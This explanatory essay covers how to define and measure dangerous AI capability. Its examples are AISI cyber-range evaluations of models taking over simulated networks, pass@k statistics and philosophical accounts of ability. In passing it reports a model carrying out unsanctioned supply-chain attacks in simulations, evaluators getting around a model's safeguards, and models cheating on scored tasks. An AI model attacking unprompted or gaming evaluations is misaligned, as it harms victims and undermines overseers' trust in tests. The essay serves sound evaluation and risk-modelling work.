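# Dangerous AI capability: a yes-or-no property of a model, or a success rate that depends on attempts and elicitation

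## What it means to say that a model can do something dangerous

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do tasks that would help someone cause serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyberattack, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy among the abilities to assess. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, usually with the model's safeguards switched off, and base decisions on the results. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a rule requires extra protections. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a since-replaced version of the AI company Anthropic's safety policy, which paired "Capability Thresholds" with "Required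 Safeguards". A model either has or has not reached a threshold, but a test yields a success rate that depends on how the evaluators ran it.

One example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built with the security firm SpecterOps. The network has four subnets and roughly 20 machines, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty.

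In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model) finished in 6 of 10. The same post listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10, up from 2 of 10 in the earlier press account, and did not explain the change.

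The April version of Mythos Preview took over such a network in three of ten attempts, so it is hard to deny that it had the capability. But a simple "yes" leaves out much of what happened in those attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average across all ten, so its seven failures must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A yes-or-no verdict would call Mythos Preview capable and Opus 4.6 incapable, although a typical failure by Mythos Preview got only slightly further than a typical attempt by Opus 4.6. It would also rate the April and May checkpoints of Mythos Preview the same, although the May checkpoint finished twice as often.

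### The terms of the test

An *attempt*, or run, starts fresh and continues until the model succeeds, fails or uses up its budget. The *single-attempt success probability*, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds under a stated test setup. Evaluators report it as *pass@1*. For the April checkpoint on The Last Ones, the best estimate of p is 0.3, but this is imprecise because it comes from only ten attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is 0.3 and the attempts are independent, pass@3 is about 66% and pass@10 about 97%. The same model is therefore much more likely to succeed against a company it attacks ten times than against one it attacks once.

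The *token budget* is the most text that a model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones and notes that Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared that limit.

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a *scaffold*, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reuses AISI's data from The Last Ones and describes the protocol behind that data as nearly identical to the one in its own main experiment. In that experiment, the scaffold was a simple loop in which the model reasoned, issued a command, read the result and repeated. When the record of the model's work exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part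 with a summary the model had written. On The Last Ones, the model was also told whether it had completed the whole task, but got no feedback on partial progress.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, compute or further training. In the April test it included an explicit instruction to attack, network access and the large token budget. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their techniques simple and did not build a special scaffold for each test, so they present their results as a lower bound on what a model can do. For a separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. It acknowledges that, because of this cap and its simple scaffold, the results understate what the models can do.

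### Ability, tendency and safeguards

AISI told Mythos Preview to break into the network, so the result is evidence of what the model can do under direction, but hardly any evidence of what it would do unprompted. Researchers use the term *propensity* for a model's tendency to use an ability in a given way when nothing compels it to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that tests in which a system completes a task generally reveal little about when it will attempt such a task. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says evaluators must assess propensity as well as capability to know how likely harm is.

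Tests of tendency differ from The Last Ones because they measure how often a model chooses to attack when it has not been ordered to. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim trusts, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. An evaluator also can't infer tendency from general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general quality with a score for how safely they behave when a dangerous option is available, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. That result doesn't show how tendency relates to skill at any particular dangerous task.

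Safeguards are separate from capability. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. These measures limit what users can get from the model, but they can fail without any change to the model itself. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards separately from its capability, and that AISI's experts found a way around them.

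Evaluators switch safeguards off in capability tests because a task counts as failed whether the model refused it or was unable to do it. The 2026 Singapore document mentions "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the training to refuse, as one way to avoid underestimating the worst case. However, results obtained this way don't describe the public product. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) states this limitation explicitly. It reports a test in which two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, took over a simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route of attack.

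### Chance and ignorance

Someone who knows that a bent coin lands heads 30% of the time still cannot predict the next toss, and more tosses will not help. This is *chance*, or aleatory uncertainty, the variation that remains when the setup and all the probabilities are known. If she tosses an unfamiliar coin ten times and gets three heads, its bias may be 30%, but a coin with a bias of 15% or 50% could plausibly give the same result. This is *ignorance*, or epistemic uncertainty, and more tosses would reduce it. AISI's ten attempts leave the same kind of ignorance about a model's true success rate. If both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45% on The Last Ones, a set of ten attempts would produce three or fewer successes about 27% of the time and six or more about 26% of the time. The two counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.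 A second AISI range, Cooling Tower, provides further evidence, because the April checkpoint could not complete it and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

The same probability can also result from different mixes of chance and ignorance. If a coin's owner thinks it is equally likely to have tails on both sides or to land heads 60% of the time, her probability for heads on the next toss is 30%, the same as for the bent coin whose bias she knew. But over ten tosses, the coin with the known bias has a 97% chance of landing heads at least once, while the other coin has only about a 50% chance, because it may have two tails and never land heads.

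### A fact about the model, or a rate in a setup

Many people think of a capability as a fact about the model, which a test detects more or less well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats capabilities as latent variables, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from results, and argues that evaluators need them to predict how a system will do on new tasks. AISI's wording often fits this view. It concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Calling the results a floor assumes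 that the model has some ability the test did not bring out.

One practical reason to define capability as the most a model can do under any conditions is that a criminal who obtains the model may use better tools and a larger budget than AISI did. A failure under tight limits may come from the limits, and McFadyen and colleagues compare such tests to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. But nobody knows how to find the most a model can do, and the 2025 Singapore document states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. The definition is also too easy to satisfy if one success under any conditions is enough, since a program that guesses passwords at random would then count as capable of opening every account.

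The rival view takes a capability to be a probability of success, defined only for a given task, scaffold, budget and starting position. McFadyen and colleagues call benchmark scores "protocol-dependent" and want evaluators to report capability as a function of the compute they allowed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues for measuring capability at a stated cost limit. AISI gives an example of a claim that states its conditions fully enough for another laboratory to check every part of it. In its testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, so long as the tasks resemble those in its suite.

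Zero Energy shows why the conditions matter even when the success rate is 100%. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Saying that the Astra models "can" do this and Sol "cannot" leaves out the conditions of the test. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the outside, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also turned off one family of Windows protections for technical reasons, and no human security team responded to the attack. The success rate with the router repaired won't be known until someone runs the test again. AISI plans a version with two starting positions,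 one inside the network and one outside.

If capability is strictly a success rate in a particular setup, a result from AISI's setup gives no grounds for expecting the same result in anyone else's. This definition also does little to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed where both Astra models succeeded, which is most naturally explained by differences between the models. A reasonable position is that every published number describes a model in a setup, and that any reason to expect a similar number in another setup depends on some lasting property of the model. How similar the numbers are has to be tested.

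Evaluators who need a yes-or-no verdict can set a rule for how many attempts must succeed. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as unlocked when a model solves it in at least two of five independent attempts, so a single lucky success is not enough. They did not apply the rule to The Last Ones, but under it a model with a true success rate of 30% there would pass about 47% of the time, and a model with a rate of 60% would pass about 91% of the time.

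### What a risk model has to be told

A risk model estimates how often harm will occur and how bad it will be by tracing the steps from potential attackers to the damage they would do. One input is the probability that an attack using the AI model succeeds. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make one attempt on a network like The Last Ones, under AISI's conditions. At a 30% success rate, the expected number of takeovers is six, but a modeller who hears that Mythos Preview "has" the capability, and takes this to mean that it always works, will count 20.

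The rate is of little use without its setup, because the setup determines which other probabilities the modeller must include. AISI's figures for The Last Ones assume that the attacker is already inside the network and that nobody is defending it, so the modeller has to add the chance of getting in and the chance of escaping notice. Mathur quotes AISI naming the same barriers for the Astra models, along with the safeguards and monitoring on the public versions. If the modeller wrongly believed that the safeguards had been on during the test, she would leave out their effect and overstate the risk. If they had been on and she multiplied by their effect again, she would understate it.

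She also needs to know how much of the 30% reflects chance and how much reflects ignorance about whether the attack works on such networks. If the success rate is known to be 30% and each of the 20 groups makes ten independent attempts, about 19 groups will succeed at least once. If the 30% is instead an average over two equally likely possibilities, that the attack never works on such networks and that it works 60% of the time, the expected number is about ten. She should not plan for ten, though, because either nearly all the groups will succeed or none will.

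## Capability as a disposition, a latent trait or a success rate

Suppose a model succeeds once in 200 attempts at taking over a simulated company network, always under the same conditions. A risk modeller can record a success rate of about 0.5% for that setup. But a safety rule may require evaluators to state whether the model has the capability, and the modeller will also want to know what to expect on a different network or with better tools. Answering either question requires some account of what a capability is. Some philosophers define what a person can do by what she would do if she tried, and others by how often she would succeed. Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests of human ability, infer a hidden trait from results on many tasks.

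### What the model would do if it tried

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Philosophers call this kind of property a *disposition*, and many have thought of abilities in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the traditional version, in which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. It also gives two well-known counterexamples. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses presumably still had the ability to make it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but cannot choose to.

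Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the idea to AI. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The golfer can still count as capable under this definition, because one miss does not show that she is unreliable. Requiring reliability also excludes UNIFORM, an imaginary program that picks each piece of text at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a working attack, but Harding and Sharadin think very few claims about its abilities are true.

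They define "tried" without assuming that a model has intentions. A model counts as trying to do a task when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output, and they propose a test with two parts. The output should change when an evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and should still answer 57 when she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model prompted to output 57 whatever the question would fail the first part, because it got the right answer without adding. The test can also expose a memorised answer, since a model that is only reciting will not get an unseen question right. A model can try, and so pass both parts, but still get its sums wrong.

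The test is harder to apply to a cyberattack. An evaluator could change the passwords and addresses on the network and check whether the model's commands change to match. But if she only rewords the instructions, the commands will probably still differ, because the model's output is partly random. She would have to judge whether the plan had stayed the same. Harding and Sharadin accept that it is sometimes hard to tell which changes are relevant, and that behaviour alone may not establish what best explains an output.

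Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and trained parameters. Everything else, including the prompt, the scaffold and the method for choosing each next word, is a background condition. A model has the capability if, under *some* set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. One success in 200 under one setup therefore cannot show that the capability is absent. If a better scaffold raised the rate to 90%, the model had the capability all along, unless the scaffold was so elaborate that they would count the combination as a new model. For the same reason, they recommend comparing two models under the conditions that suit each one best, even if those conditions differ.

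Their protocol also requires the evaluator to discard outputs where the model did not try. If the model refused in 150 of the 200 attempts, it has one success in 50. If it refused in 199, it has a perfect success rate, but from a single try. Harding and Sharadin warn against making claims about an ability that a model tries to use on only a very narrow range of test questions. If all 200 were real attempts, the success rate is 0.5%, which isn't reliable in any ordinary sense.

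The definition gives no number for how reliably the model must succeed, so the evaluator still has to set a threshold. Harding and Sharadin say in a footnote that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones, such as producing hate speech, any situation in which the model succeeds may be a concern. On that standard, one success in 200 could be enough. The evaluator also has to choose the test tasks and which prompts and scaffolds to try, since nobody can try them all.

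She must also decide whether to measure success over repeated attempts at one task or over different tasks. Harding and Sharadin's "reliably" refers to success across different test questions, whereas 200 attempts at one network repeat the same question. Two models could each make one attempt on each of 200 different networks and succeed once, even if the first will always beat that one network and never any other, while the second has a 0.5% chance against every network. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) offers a way to distinguish such cases. It groups test items with similar conditions into "capability slices", and defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over one or more slices. The first model has a dependable capability on a very narrow slice, and the second has a weak one across all the networks.

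Training a model to refuse raises a problem like that of the red sweets. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training, mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and leaves its success when it tries unaffected. If the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, most people would say it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. As a possible fix, Harding and Sharadin point to requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the probability that it produces the relevant text.

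By contrast, they say, a model with a perfect filter on its outputs keeps its general ability but can't use it in that product, much as a glass wrapped in packaging is still fragile.

### Success in enough of the relevant situations

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defines ability by frequency of success alone. In its simplest form, her definition says that an agent has the ability to do something if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. For things that people do without intending to, such as digesting food, Jaster replaces the intention with a trigger, meaning something to which the behaviour is a successful response. An instruction to attack could serve as the trigger for a model, so an evaluator can use the account without deciding whether models have intentions.

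Jaster separates this proportion, the *modal success rate*, from the agent's *track record*, which covers only what she has done. The model's track record is one success in 200 attempts. Its success rate over all the attempts it might have made could be quite different. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate in that setup runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. More attempts in the same setup would provide little evidence about other situations that may be relevant, such as attacks on networks with different software.

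The relevant situations depend on who is asking and why. A company that wants to know whether the model could break into its own network should count situations with that network's defences in place. A developer about to publish a model's parameters has to count situations where the model uses any scaffold that a stranger might build.

Ability also comes in degrees, which Jaster measures by reliability, or how often the agent succeeds, and achievement, or how well she performs. In some contexts only her best performance matters, in others the average or the worst. This choice can make a large difference, as in Claude Mythos Preview's April results on The Last Ones. Its reliability was 30%, and if completed steps count as achievement, its average was 69% and its best was 100%. Jaster offers a toy formula for ability, a weighted sum of reliability and achievement. With weights of one half each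 and the average as the measure of achievement, the April model scores about 0.49. The test results don't determine the weights, so whoever uses the score has to justify them.

Context also determines how reliably someone must succeed before people say that they simply "can" do something. A poor driver may truthfully say that she can drive when someone needs a car moved across an empty car park, and truthfully deny it when the car has to cross a crowded city. Jaster says that a darts player who hits the bullseye once in 100 throws does not usually count as able to hit it, but does in some contexts. The same goes for a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts. It is natural to say that the model cannot do the job if one failed attack would get the attacker caught, but that it can if failures have no consequences and the attacker can keep trying.

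### One lucky hit

The philosopher Anthony Kenny objected to the idea that "can" expresses a kind of possibility. Whatever happens is possible, so on that view anyone who has done something must have been able to do it. But "a hopeless darts player may, once in a lifetime, hit the bull" (Kenny 1976, *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, quoted in Jaster). He cannot repeat it, because he lacks the ability. Kikkert (2022) describes several later accounts that exclude luck by counting a success as an exercise of an ability only if the agent would also succeed in similar circumstances.

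One success therefore doesn't prove that a model has a capability, though a low success rate doesn't prove that the success was luck. Even a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye at some steady rate, and he is hopeless because that rate is no higher than it would be if he threw without aiming. For a model, the natural comparison is the success rate from blind guessing. A program that guesses a three-digit code at random 200 times has about an 18% chance of getting it right at least once, so a single success in that test is weak evidence of skill.

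If each of the 32 steps in a long attack required choosing the right command from only ten equally plausible ones, an attacker guessing at random would complete the attack about once in 10<sup>32</sup> attempts. Guessing could not explain a model's one success in 200 attempts, provided the test had no flaw that gave away the answer. A second success would strengthen the case, but at a true rate of 0.5%, evaluators would need about 600 further attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

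For that network under those conditions, a modeller should use the same 0.5% whether it comes from guessing or from unreliable skill. The difference matters when she predicts results for other networks or conditions. Better tools or an easier network will probably help a model that understands most of the attack but often fails near the end. They won't help a program that guesses codes, unless they let it make more guesses or shorten the code.

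### A score that predicts rates

Psychometricians make such predictions with *item response theory*, which relates a test-taker's unobserved ability to her chance of getting each question right. A common version is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty are measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The number a, called the slope or discrimination, controls how sharply that chance rises as ability increases relative to difficulty.

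If the model with one success in 200 has a true success rate of 0.5% and a is 1, its ability is about 5.3 units below the difficulty of the network. A successor with two more units of ability would succeed 3.6% of the time, and one with 5.3 more units would succeed half the time. If a is 2, the original gap is about 2.6 units, and two more units of ability would raise the rate to about 22%. Evaluators can't determine a or the model's ability from the result on one network, since a weak model on an easy task can have the same success rate as a strong model on a hard one. They need results from several models on many tasks to separate them.

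METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, avoids part of this problem by using the time humans take to complete a task as a proxy for its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's *time horizon* is the human task length at which the curve gives a stated success rate, usually 50%. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from eight hours to 16.

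For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, and a is 0.6 when difficulty is counted in doublings of task length. A 16-hour task is three doublings longer, so the predicted success rate is 14%. The predicted rate reaches 80% for tasks that take a human about 24 minutes. The same curve gives a 0.5% rate for tasks of about 900 hours, but that figure is unreliable without results from tasks of about that length. The horizon also depends on the token budget and on how evaluators score runs in which the model cheated.

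The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses scores on whole benchmarks and estimates the benchmarks' difficulty from the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences between ability and difficulty affect the predictions, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. GPT-4, from March 2023, then has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for GPT-5 and 26% for GPT-4. The published index uses the same approach with a different scale and regularly updated data.

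Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores were closely related to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Two methods that measure difficulty differently thus rank models similarly, which supports the idea that both measure some lasting difference between models. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Similarly, a general score could understate the risk from a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks.

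These fits are also weakest for rare successes. On the newest and hardest benchmarks, most models score close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat and large differences in ability barely change the score. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

A latent score predicts success rates, and no score marks the point where a model begins to "have" a capability. The formula never gives exactly 0% or 100%, and the 50% mark is a convention. AISI used 80% in its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a regulator worried about rare successes could choose 1%. *Position* (2025) calls for evaluators to state what they assume about the structure of a capability and to treat benchmark results as evidence from which to infer it. Someone who needs a yes-or-no verdict must still choose a success rate and the tasks on which the model has to reach it.

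### How far the accounts conflict

A glass is much more likely to break if it falls on stone than on carpet, although its structure is the same in both cases. Similarly, a language model's trained parameters normally stay fixed between attempts, and they give the model a separate success rate for each set of conditions.

The accounts disagree largely about how to summarise that range. Harding and Sharadin look for conditions under which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. Jaster takes the proportion of successes across the situations that matter to whoever is asking. An item response fit reduces the whole range to an ability score and predicts each success rate from that score and the difficulty of the task. Without contradiction, a model could succeed unreliably in one test, have a high success rate under better conditions and have a middling ability score.

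Harding and Sharadin's original definition and Jaster's definition really do conflict over a model perfectly trained to refuse. The model may still have the capability under the first, but it lacks it under Jaster's if the relevant situations include none in which it tries. Jaster likewise concludes that a patient in a coma lacks the ability to raise her arm, because the patient cannot form the intention to do so. However, if the relevant situations include ones in which a thief has removed the model's refusal training, the proportion of successes will depend on how well the altered model performs.

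The accounts also differ on undiscovered prompts. Suppose the model with one success in 200 would succeed 95% of the time, across many networks, if someone gave it an odd prompt that nobody has found yet. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model already has the capability. On Jaster's, that depends on whether the relevant situations include ones where someone finds the prompt. A latent score fitted to ordinary tests would badly underestimate the model's success rate with the prompt. A developer who is about to publish the model's parameters has reason to search for such prompts, because anyone who finds one later can keep using it.

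## Success at one attempt and success within many: the arithmetic

A model that takes over a company network in 0.5% of attempts will almost certainly fail if an attacker uses it once. Over 100 independent attempts, it has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and over 1,000, the chance is more than 99%. This calculation is easy for one task with a known success rate, harder for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, and harder still when someone wants to predict the result of more attempts than the evaluators made.

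### Repeated attempts at one task

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Attempts are *independent* if the result of one does not change the chances of another. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is then 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one succeeds, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

The probability that all k attempts succeed is p<sup>k</sup>. At a success rate of 30%, three attempts all succeed less than 3% of the time.

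When p is small, pass@k at first grows almost in proportion to k, so ten attempts at p = 0.5% give a nearly 5% chance of at least one success. Pass@k reaches 50% after about 0.7/p attempts (139 for p = 0.5%) and then levels off towards 100%. Each further attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts fail by 1 − p, so for any single task that chance falls exponentially with k.

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that this assumption excludes methods in which later attempts build on earlier ones, such as repairing a program after seeing its error messages. An attacker may do better than the formula predicts if he learns from his failures, or worse if he alerts the defenders.

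### Estimating pass@k from a few attempts

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from the attempts they have. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives estimates that are consistently too low.

An example with two attempts shows why. Suppose the true p is 50%, so pass@2 is 75%. An evaluator makes two attempts and puts the share that succeeded into the formula. She gets 0% if both fail, which happens a quarter of the time, 75% if one succeeds, which happens half the time, and 100% if both succeed, which happens a quarter of the time. Her average answer is 62.5%. The curve of pass@k against p flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the answer more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

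Chen and colleagues' estimator avoids this bias by counting groups of attempts. If c of n attempts succeeded, there are C(n, k) ways to choose a group of k attempts, and C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures. The estimate is the share of groups with at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With two attempts and k = 2 there is only one group, so the evaluator estimates 100% if either attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise. At least one succeeds 75% of the time, so her average estimate is now correct. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and 35 of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contained only failures. The estimated pass@3 is therefore 71%, compared with 66% from putting 0.3 into the formula.

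An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but any one estimate can be far off. If three of ten attempts succeed, every group of eight contains a success, because only seven failed. The estimated pass@8 is therefore 100%, although a true success rate of 30% would give 94%. If all ten attempts fail, the estimate is zero for every k up to ten. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) cautions that an estimate of zero does not mean the true probability is zero. The estimator also can't give pass@11 from ten attempts, because it needs at least k attempts to estimate pass@k.

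### Why an average success rate misleads

Evaluators usually run a model on many tasks and report an average. To get pass@k for the whole set, they have to calculate it for each task and then average the results. If they average the success rates first and put that average into the formula, they can get a very different answer.

Three hypothetical sets of tasks all have an average success rate of 10%. In the *even* set, every task has a success rate, p, of 0.1. In the *split* set, the model always succeeds at a tenth of the tasks and never at the rest. In the *spread* set, p follows a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution. Beta distributions are a standard way to describe how probabilities vary, and their two parameters control how many values lie near 0 and near 1. In this set, about 62% of tasks have a success rate below 1%, and about 8% have a rate above 50%.

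| Task set | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | All ten attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10% | 65% | 99.997% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Spread | 10% | 26% | 41% | 1.3% |
| Split | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who knew only the average would put 0.1 into the formula and get the answers for the even set. These are too high for any other set with that average, again because the curve flattens. Extra attempts add little on tasks the model already solves reliably, too little to make up for the tasks it hardly ever solves.

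Results in the even set vary only because of chance, while results in the split set vary only because the tasks differ, since repeating an attempt there always gives the same result. Milletarì and Kundu give a formula that separates these two sources of variation. For a single attempt at a randomly chosen task, the variance of the result is the average of p(1 − p), which comes from chance, plus the variance of p between tasks. The total is 0.09 in all three sets, and in the spread set each source contributes 0.045.

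When someone has to predict success on a single untested task, variation between tasks becomes uncertainty about that task. Suppose a risk modeller has to predict the success of an attack on an untested network, and treats the network as a random draw from one of these sets. Her probability of success on the first attempt is 10% whichever set she uses. If that attempt fails, her probability for the second is still 10% in the even set, but falls to 5% in the spread set and to zero in the split set. After ten failures, it is still 10% in the even set but only 0.9% in the spread set, because the failures are evidence that this network is one of the hard ones. These changing probabilities produce the 26% figure for the spread set. The first attempt fails with probability 90%, the second then fails with probability 95%, the third with 96.7%, and so on up to 99% for the tenth. Multiplying these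 gives a 74% chance that all ten fail, and so a 26% chance that at least one succeeds.

The average rate does give the right answer when each attempt is at a different, randomly chosen task. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at one target from the split set has a 10% chance of succeeding. If he makes one attempt at each of 100 targets drawn at random from a large pool with the same split, he has a 99.997% chance of breaking into at least one.

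### GPT-6 Astra on 262 compiled programs

Real test results usually lie between these extremes. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested models on reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. They wrote 19 new programs and compiled them into 262 versions, many with extra protection against analysis. Each version came with six tasks, and an attempt succeeded only if the model completed all six.

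OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each version, at its highest reasoning setting, with its cyber safeguards off and no limit on its budget. If it had the same chance of success on every version, the results would have looked quite different:

| Successes in four attempts | Versions observed | Versions expected if p were 88% for all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 191 | about 157 |
| 3 | 33 | about 86 |
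| 2 | 23 | about 18 |
| 1 | 13 | about 2 |
| 0 | 2 | about 0 |

Astra succeeded in 922 of its 1,048 attempts, so pass@1 is 88%. It solved 260 of the 262 versions at least once in four attempts, so pass@4 is 99%. It solved 191 of them all four times, a rate of 73%. Pass@2, estimated from the same counts, averages 95% over all the versions. A version that Astra solved once in four attempts contributes 1/2 to that average, because half of the possible pairs of attempts include the success, and one that it solved twice contributes 5/6.

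All of these figures describe the same model in the same test. The 99% is the relevant figure for someone who needs one correct analysis and can tell which of four is correct, while the 73% matters to someone who needs the model to be right every time. If Astra's success rate had been 88% on every version, it would have solved only 60% of them in all four attempts. By Milletarì and Kundu's formula, about 70% of the variance in its results was chance and about 30% came from differences between versions. Many versions share the same underlying program, though, so they are not independent examples of software.

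The average is a much worse guide for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Its pass@1 in the same kind of test was 55.8%, which gives a pass@4 of 96% under the formula, but the measured figure was 68.7%. Sol succeeded in every attempt at the file-compression programs written in Go but in only 1.6% of its attempts at games written in Rust, so extra attempts were no use on the former and little use on the latter.

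Allowing more attempts can also change which model scores higher. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 had a pass@1 of 53.9%, slightly above Astra's 52.3% at its lowest reasoning setting. With four attempts, Astra at that setting led 67.2% to 61.8%. Mythos 5.1 was nearly perfect on network protocols and file formats and failed all 64 of its attempts at the Rust games, which is close to a split between tasks a model always solves and tasks it never solves, where extra attempts don't help. The two companies' models ran in different scaffolds and with slightly different instructions on one group of tasks, so the comparison isn't purely between models.

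Further training can have a similar effect. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of the open model Qwen with a copy trained further with reinforcement learning, on about 500 simulated business tasks. The extra training raised average single-attempt success by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. At five attempts the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at 20 it had almost disappeared. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues for reporting pass@k at several values up to 256 because pass@1 and pass@k at large k can move in opposite directions. If training changed the even set so that the model always succeeded at a fifth of the tasks and never at the rest, pass@1 would double to 20%, but pass@100 would fall from nearly 100% to 20%.

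### How hard tasks produce a power law

The spread set improves slowly after the first few attempts. Its pass@k is 41% at 100 attempts, 53% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000. Researchers found similarly slow improvement in real models before they had a good explanation for it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts at mathematical problems. They found that average success followed this pattern:

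−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k<sup>−b</sup>

The constants a and b depended on the model and the benchmark. Once a model has solved most of the problems, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the share still unsolved. Under this pattern, each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts the unsolved share by the same factor. This *power law* decline is much slower than the exponential decline that the pass@k formula gives for a single task.

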